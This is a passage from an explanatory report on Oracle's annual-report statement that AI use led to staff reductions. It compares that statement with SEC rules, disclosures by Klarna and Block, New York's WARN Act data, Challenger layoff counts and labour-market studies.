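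The SEC has punished companies for false claims about AI, but those claims were much easier to check. In March 2024 two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, agreed to pay a total of $400,000 over claims that they used AI in ways they did not. In April 2025 the SEC sued the founder of Nate, a shopping app, alleging that he raised more than $42 million by claiming that AI completed purchases that contract workers actually processed by hand.

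The closest comparison is Presto Automation, another listed company that wrote about AI and human labour. It claimed that the AI system it sold for taking drive-through orders eliminated the need for human order-takers, but the SEC found in January 2025 that most orders still needed human help. The SEC could test Presto's claim by looking at how many orders people had handled, while there is no equivalent test for Oracle's sentence. All of these cases were also about what an AI product could do or whether a company used it, not the reasons for a layoff.

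### Do changes to an annual report tell investors anything?

Even if nobody could win a lawsuit over the AI sentence, its addition might be informative. *Lazy Prices* (2020), by Lauren Cohen, Christopher Malloy and Quoc Nguyen, is the best-known research on such changes. It compares the wording of US companies' annual and quarterly reports from 1995 to 2014 with that of their earlier reports.

Most companies copy much of the text from one report to the next. Cohen and colleagues found that buying shares in companies that changed their text least and betting against those that changed it most would have beaten standard benchmarks by up to 1.88% a month, or over 22% a year. Changes to the risk factors were among the most informative. Share prices reacted little when the reports came out but moved over the following months, which suggests that investors had overlooked the changes.

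This result supports paying more attention to the AI sentence than to text Oracle carried over from the year before, but it doesn't show that the sentence is bad news for shareholders. The result is an average across thousands of reports, and a company can change its wording for many reasons, including new lawyers. Investors also didn't overlook this change, because Reuters and many other outlets reported it.

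The strategy probably works less well today. In a 2016 study, R. David McLean and Jeffrey Pontiff examined 97 published ways of predicting share returns and found that the extra returns were 58% lower after publication. Companies have also adapted. In *How to Talk When a Machine Is Listening* (2023), Sean Cao and colleagues found that companies whose reports attract more automated downloads avoid words that software is likely to classify as negative.

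Ole-Kristian Hope, Danqi Hu and Hai Lu (2016) measured the specificity of companies' risk factors by counting details such as names, places, dates and amounts of money. Markets reacted more strongly to reports with more specific risk factors, and analysts were better able to assess the companies' risks. Oracle's sentence about AI and jobs contains none of these details, which helps explain why it is frustrating to read. Anne Beatty, Lin Cheng and Haiwen Zhang (2019) found that markets responded less to new risk disclosures after the 2008 financial crisis than before it, which fits the complaint that companies increasingly write such disclosures to avoid lawsuits.

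### What Oracle left out of its results statements

Many more people read a company's results statement than its list of risks. Oracle did not mention layoffs or its number of employees in the main text of either results statement it issued around its two large rounds of layoffs in 2026, in June and September.

The June statement came ten weeks after the dismissals of 31 March. The closest Oracle came to mentioning them was the phrase "operating efficiency actions".

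Oracle dropped even that phrase in September. It attributed its higher operating income, before restructuring and some other costs, to "continued broad-based demand" for its cloud products. Oracle published the statement one day before it enlarged the restructuring plan and four days before the next layoffs began. The only hint of either was a new item about restructuring in the closing list of risks.

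Oracle wasn't necessarily breaking any rule. A company can generally choose what to emphasise in a results statement, as long as what it includes isn't misleading. Both statements also refer readers to the risk factors in Oracle's filings, and the bigger restructuring budget was public the next day. But the annual report is more credible on this point because Oracle acknowledged in it what both statements had left out.

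### Could the sentence disappear from future reports?

The SEC is reconsidering these rules. In *SEC Chair Atkins on Reforming Regulation S-K*, Atkins announced a comprehensive review and complained that companies have to publish a great deal of immaterial information. In his February speech, he suggested two ways to shorten risk factors. The SEC or the companies could publish a standard list of risks that apply to almost every company, separately from the annual report. Alternatively, the SEC could create a safe harbour for companies that fail to mention the effects of widely publicised events likely to affect most businesses.

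Either change might give Oracle a reason to drop the AI sentence. Atkins's examples of common risks were new laws, geopolitical problems and natural disasters, so it isn't clear that he would include AI. But many companies could now argue that AI's effect on jobs is a general development rather than a risk specific to them.

John Jenkins, a securities lawyer, doubts that the SEC can solve the problem. In *Disclosure Reform* (2026), he points out that the agency can protect companies only from liability under the securities laws, and that companies can also face claims over their disclosures under other laws. Cautious lawyers might therefore keep the warnings.

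The SEC could also reconsider its requirement that companies describe their workforce, according to a Mondaq article on the agency's review. If the SEC removed the requirement, Oracle might no longer have to publish the staff total that showed the fall of 21,000.

So far the SEC's proposals have focused on other matters. In May 2026 it proposed letting more than 80% of listed companies disclose less because of their size, but Oracle is far too large to qualify. The SEC's *Executive Compensation Disclosure Reform* (2026), published in November, would amend several parts of Regulation S-K but not Item 105 or Item 101. It is still a proposal, and Morrison Foerster's *SEC Proposes Executive and Director Compensation Disclosure Reforms* (2026) notes that the existing requirements remain in effect.

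## What have other companies told regulators about AI and job cuts?

Fifteen months before Oracle told the SEC that AI had reduced its workforce, Klarna, a Swedish lender, told the regulator that AI was partly responsible for a large fall in its own staff, and it gave the numbers. Such disclosures are still unusual, as CXM noted when it called Oracle's "rare". Few of the largest US companies mention AI at all when they explain a restructuring in an annual report.

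### Klarna's prospectus

Klarna, which lets shoppers pay in instalments, filed on 14 March 2025 to sell shares to the American public, according to Renaissance Capital's *E-commerce payment plans provider Klarna Group files for an estimated $1 billion* (2025). A company that does this must give investors a prospectus describing its business and risks.

Klarna attributed its shrinking staff to a decision to reduce headcount and "drive operational efficiency by leveraging AI in our business", according to the trade publication Banking Dive. Its full-time workforce fell 38%, from 5,527 at the end of 2022 to 3,422 at the end of 2024. Klarna also wrote that it expected the number "to continue to decrease", which is firmer than Oracle's "may continue".

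Klarna did not say how much of the fall was due to AI, though. It named a second cause in the same sentence, "focusing on what really matters to our mission", which could mean closing projects unrelated to AI. Its figures are also year-end totals, like Oracle's, so they don't separate dismissals from jobs it left unfilled.

Six months later, Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said the company may have gone too far in using AI to cut costs at the expense of service and product improvement, as Reuters' *Europe's AI poster child Klarna taps the brakes on chatbots* (2025) reports. The prospectus can still be accurate, because a company can cut staff because of AI and later find that the AI was a poor substitute. Oracle's words "have resulted" would likewise still be true if the company later had to rehire some of the people it dismissed.

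### Block's three explanations

Block, the American company behind the payment services Square and Cash App, explained one round of job cuts in three ways on 26 February 2026.

Block made the boldest statement about AI and job cuts, in a shareholder letter attached to its *Form 8-K* (2026). Jack Dorsey, who runs the company, announced that Block would shrink from over 10,000 people to just under 6,000. He gave AI, which he called "intelligence tools", as the main reason, and wrote that a much smaller team using them "can do more and do it better".

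In the body of the same Form 8-K, Block reported the plan under Item 2.05, which requires companies to disclose large restructuring costs and explain what led to them. Block wrote that the plan would "better align our organizational structure with our operating model and strategic priorities". It expected to cut more than 40% of its staff at a cost of $450 million to $500 million. Block did not give AI as a reason in this item and mentioned it only further down, among the risks.

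*Myths and reality*, a study by Orgvue, which sells workforce-planning software, quotes a risk factor from Block's annual report. In it, Block warned that running the business with fewer people would depend partly on its AI tools, which "may not perform as expected". The passage presents AI as something Block needs for the cuts to work, but leaves open whether AI was the reason for them.

Block furnished the letter to the SEC rather than filing it, so Block's strongest claim about AI isn't subject to one of the liability rules that apply to the other two documents. Oracle, by contrast, made its plainest statement about job losses in its annual report, which it filed.

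Investors liked Dorsey's explanation, and Orgvue notes that Block's shares rose by 25% after the announcement. CFO Dive gives a less flattering explanation, based on Block's earlier filings. The company grew from 5,477 employees in fiscal 2020 to 10,205 in fiscal 2025, so the cuts returned it to roughly its fiscal 2020 size. J. P. Gownder, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, thought AI had "probably played a minor role".

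The table sets Oracle's sentence beside what Klarna and Block wrote.

| Document | What it contains about AI and staff | Past or future | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Klarna, prospectus, March 2025 | Staff fell after a decision to cut headcount and use AI | Past, with a firm prediction | 5,527 to 3,422 in two years |
| Block, shareholder letter, February 2026 | AI tools let a much smaller team do more | Present and future | Over 10,000 to just under 6,000 |
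| Block, Form 8-K, Item 2.05, February 2026 | Cuts will align the organisation with its strategy; AI not given as a reason | Future | More than 40% of staff |
| Block, annual report, February 2026 | A smaller workforce will depend partly on AI tools | Future | None in the passage Orgvue quotes |
| Oracle, annual report, June 2026 | Use of AI has led to staff reductions | Past, with a possibility of more | None |

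Oracle's sentence is the vaguest of those that attribute job cuts to AI, because it doesn't refer to a particular reduction. Klarna and Block both linked their claims to a specific one, so a reader can compare those claims with later headcounts and results.

### Claims made in memos and interviews

Some of the best-known statements about AI and jobs were made outside regulatory filings. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, told employees in a June 2025 memo that he expected AI to reduce its corporate workforce over the next few years. Amazon has since disclosed plans to cut about 30,000 corporate jobs, according to Human Resources Director's *Oracle cuts 21,000 jobs as AI reshapes tech workforce*. But Orgvue, which draws on Amazon's announcements, describes the restructuring as an effort to remove bureaucracy and management layers.

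Salesforce's chief executive said on a podcast that he needed "less heads". Founder Reports' *AI Layoffs by Company* (2026) links the remark to the loss of roughly 4,000 customer service jobs. This is more specific than Oracle's sentence because it identifies a department and a number, but the remark was offhand, and Salesforce sells AI customer service software.

Other filings may be more similar to Oracle's. The D&O Diary, a blog about company directors' legal liability, mentions disclosures by IBM, Salesforce and Pinterest about AI-related workforce reductions after large layoffs. But "AI-related" could describe a company that replaced people with software or one that dismissed them to free up money for AI products.

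### How often do annual reports connect AI with restructuring?

The best evidence on how rare Oracle's disclosure is comes from Orgvue, which reviewed the annual reports of 475 companies in the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue. About 52% of them had reported a restructuring in the previous year. The reports mentioned AI or automation in connection with fewer than 10% of those restructurings. If each company reported one restructuring, that is fewer than 25 companies.

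Companies usually gave more traditional reasons. They attributed 73% of the restructurings to cutting costs or simplifying the organisation, 24% to changes in where they operate, and 13% to mergers or the sale of businesses. Some gave more than one reason.

Nearly all the companies (94%) listed AI as a possible risk, but only 27% described a specific use of it inside the business. Another 36% made general remarks, such as a warning that they might fail to integrate AI into their processes. Oracle's sentence falls somewhere between these groups, because it reports a real effect on staff without naming the tool or the task.

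Orgvue's count probably overstates how many companies have made a statement like Oracle's, because it includes companies that refer to AI in connection with a restructuring without saying that AI reduced their workforce. They may be moving staff into AI development, for example. On the other hand, the figures are for 2025, and companies have blamed AI for job cuts much more often in 2026. Orgvue also has some interest in a low number, since it advises companies to plan their workforce carefully before they cut jobs.

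The count can't show how often AI contributed to a restructuring, because SEC rules don't require companies to give the cause of job cuts in their annual reports. A count could also easily misclassify companies. For example, someone who read only management's discussion in Oracle's latest report would have put Oracle among the companies that did not connect AI with their restructuring.

Academic research on annual reports has so far covered AI more broadly than job cuts. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025) includes a keyword search of about 7,000 filings a year for 2020 to 2024. Such a search can measure how quickly companies began to write about AI, but it doesn't distinguish a warning about a faulty chatbot from an admission about job cuts. The period also ends well before the layoffs at Block and Oracle.

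### New York's checkbox

New York's WARN Act requires employers with at least 50 full-time staff to give the state advance warning of large layoffs, generally those of 25 people or more. In January 2025 Governor Kathy Hochul told the state's labour department to collect more information from these employers. Since March 2025 the notice form has included a question about whether "technological innovation or automation" contributed to the layoffs, according to an article in the National Law Review. Employers answer by ticking a box and then naming the technology.

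After a little more than a year, over 160 companies had filed notices and none of them had blamed AI or automation.

That result is striking because the question covers any layoff to which AI contributed, even if AI wasn't the main reason. If one in twenty of those companies had said yes, the state would have had about eight positive answers.

One possible explanation is that AI played little part in these layoffs. The form also doesn't capture some of AI's effects, because a company has no layoff to report if it stops replacing people who resign or dismisses only a few people at a time.

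Employers also have little to gain by ticking the box. Investors may reward a company for becoming more efficient through AI, but the labour department does not, and the first company to say yes could expect a lot of publicity. There might also be a direct cost, since SHRM, an association of human resources professionals, describes a proposal that would require employers to give workers access to training if AI was the reason for a mass layoff. Shawn Matthew Clark, an employment lawyer at the firm Littler, pointed out that the governor's proposal gave no guidance on how to present the information or how the state would use it. A cautious personnel manager who is unsure whether a coding assistant "contributed" to a layoff will probably leave the box empty.

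The result is therefore better evidence of what employers are willing to report than of what AI has done. But it makes Oracle's sentence look less like routine compliance, since so many employers left AI out even when the state asked about it.

In January 2026 State Senator Jeremy Cooney introduced *An Act to amend the labor law* (2026), which would give the question a firmer legal basis by adding a duty to disclose AI or automation as a factor in workforce reductions to New York's WARN Act. The Senate sent the bill to its labour committee. A legal duty might make employers take the question more seriously, but they would still have to judge for themselves whether AI was a factor.

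### The Hawley–Warner bill

A bill in the US Congress would go further and require numbers. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, and Mark Warner, a Democrat from Virginia, introduced the *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act* (2025) on 5 November 2025. Under the bill, the Department of Labor would publish a report on layoffs linked to AI, using figures that federal agencies and major companies would have to submit, according to Office of Sen. Mark Warner's *Warner, Hawley to Introduce Bipartisan Legislation* (2025). Broadband Breakfast's *Senators Introduce Bill Requiring Transparency on AI Job Losses* (2025) adds that the department would publish the data quarterly and include retraining and hiring.

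The Senate referred the bill to its Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions. GovAI's *How Congress Is Approaching AI's Labor Market Impacts* counts six bills on AI and the labour market introduced in Congress in the year to mid-March 2026, including this one. If the bill does not become law before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and its supporters would have to introduce it again.

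If the bill had been law in the spring of 2026, Oracle would have had to report how many layoffs it attributes to AI. It would also have had to report on the people it had hired because of AI and on retraining, which its annual report mentions only to warn that it might not succeed. Readers could then have compared Oracle's disclosures from quarter to quarter and with those of its competitors.

The figure would still have depended on Oracle's own judgment about which layoffs were related to AI. In the database team example, where cloud spending and an AI tool both played a part, Oracle could have reported all eight layoffs or none, depending on how the law defined an AI-related layoff. New York's experience suggests that many companies would report none if the definition allowed it. The Department of Labor would need a clear rule for layoffs with several causes and some power to question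 companies' answers.

A report on the American workforce might also leave out Oracle's employees in other countries, where about 12,000 of the company's net fall of 21,000 employees occurred.

### Counting the reasons employers give

Most news reports on AI and layoffs rely on Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a Chicago firm that helps dismissed employees find new jobs. Each month it publishes a count of the job cuts US employers have announced, sorted by the reason given. CME Group (2026) explains that the count draws on layoff data from state labour departments, and advises caution because the count doesn't separate cuts planned for the near future from those planned for much later.

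The totals in the table come from Blumenfeld (2026), in *Challenger Report*. The figures for AI come from Human Resources Director's *AI job cuts near 21,000, the highest monthly total since May* (2026) and CME Group.

| Period | Announced job cuts | AI given as a reason | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–November 2025 | 1,170,821 | 54,694 | 5% |
| January–November 2026 | 692,510 | 142,393 | 21% |
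| May 2026 | 97,006 | 38,579 | 40% |
| October 2026 | 43,994 | 1,265 | 3% |
| November 2026 | 75,321 | 20,992 | 28% |

Employers blamed AI for more than two and a half times as many cuts in 2026 as in the same months of 2025, although they announced far fewer cuts overall. This rise in AI's share helps explain why Challenger's figures differ from Orgvue's. In 2025, when Orgvue found AI in fewer than a tenth of restructurings, AI's share of the cuts Challenger counted was also low.

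Dorsey forecast in February that most companies would make changes like Block's within a year. By the end of November, there was no sign of this in the total number of announced job cuts, which had fallen.

The monthly figures swing too much to reflect the steady spread of a technology. A few large announcements can move the total, and this seems to have happened in November. Procter & Gamble, which makes household goods, announced that month that it would cut 20–30% of the staff in its supply operations by 2030, partly because of AI. Announced cuts in Ohio, where the company is based, rose to 15,790 from 1,380 a year earlier. Its plan very probably accounts for most of the Ohio cuts, and perhaps for most of the month's AI total. If so, many of the 20,992 jobs in that AI total still exist and may for years.

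Procter & Gamble's announcement, which gave AI as one reason among several, also shows why counting stated reasons is different from counting causes. Challenger appears to count each cut under only one reason, since Human Resources Director adds the cuts attributed to AI to those attributed to economic conditions and gets 61% of the November total. If so, a cut with several causes counts entirely towards one of them. This overstates AI's effect when a cut is counted under AI but AI was a minor reason, and leaves it out when the employer gave "restructuring" as the reason but used AI to manage with fewer people.

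Oracle's layoffs would be hard to classify in such a count. The reason given in its emails of 31 March would have put them under restructuring. After the annual report came out twelve weeks later, someone could have counted some of them under AI, but would not have known how many.

Challenger's figures are still a useful record of the reasons employers choose to give for job cuts. They show that employers cite AI much more often than they used to, and that companies outside technology now do so too. Insurers announced 5,711 cuts in November, the most Challenger has recorded for the industry in any month, and one insurer, Allstate, cited AI as a factor.

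### Does AI's effect appear in employment figures?

If AI were replacing workers on a large scale, signs of it should appear in data that don't depend on what employers say. So far the signs are limited.

The clearest findings concern young people. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (August 2026), the Stanford researchers Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. They did not find that AI was displacing workers in general.

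An employer can produce such a gap by hiring fewer beginners, without laying anyone off. That would reduce its headcount but would not appear in New York's layoff notices. It also doesn't look much like what happened at Oracle on 31 March, when the people who lost their jobs included senior engineers and program managers. The study therefore makes it more plausible that AI reduces employment somewhere, but gives little support to the claim that AI caused those layoffs.

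*AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) compares AI adoption at large US companies with their headcount from 2016 to 2025. Outside the technology sector, the two were only weakly connected, and average headcount was much the same at every level of adoption. The study suggests that companies may have cut some jobs while creating others, or that the effect on employment may be delayed. Its data end before the large layoffs of 2026. Because it compares companies of very different sizes, it can't show how many people any one of them would have employed without AI.

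In early 2026, Gallup asked people who were unemployed because of a layoff to describe the main cause in their own words, and only 1% named AI. Their answers are useful because, unlike companies, they have no need to impress investors. But laid-off workers often don't know why their employer chose them. An Oracle employee who had only the email could not have told Gallup whether AI was involved.

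Employers report a larger role for AI in surveys. S&P Global found that among large companies, the share reporting job losses from AI was 8 percentage points higher than the share reporting gains. It also found that 83% of the companies in its index of 1,200 large firms worldwide had fewer employees in January 2026 than a year earlier, and concluded that AI alone could not explain such a widespread fall. In Orgvue's figures, by contrast, only 46% of Fortune 500 companies reported a decrease, and their combined workforce grew slightly. The two groups of companies differ, but probably not by enough to explain the gap.

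Economists who follow the labour market were still sceptical in the autumn. Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) quotes Elena Magrini of Lightcast, which analyses job market data, as saying "we are not seeing" mass replacement of workers. Ryan Nunn, research director of the Yale Budget Lab, told CFO Brew that hiring in finance and insurance had softened a little as the industry adopted AI. Hiring had also softened in the rest of the economy, so AI's contribution is hard to pick out.

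None of this contradicts Oracle's sentence. Oracle's 21,000 jobs are a very small part of the world's employment, so AI could have eliminated many of them without visibly affecting national statistics. Those statistics can't confirm the sentence either, because they don't show why one company cut staff.
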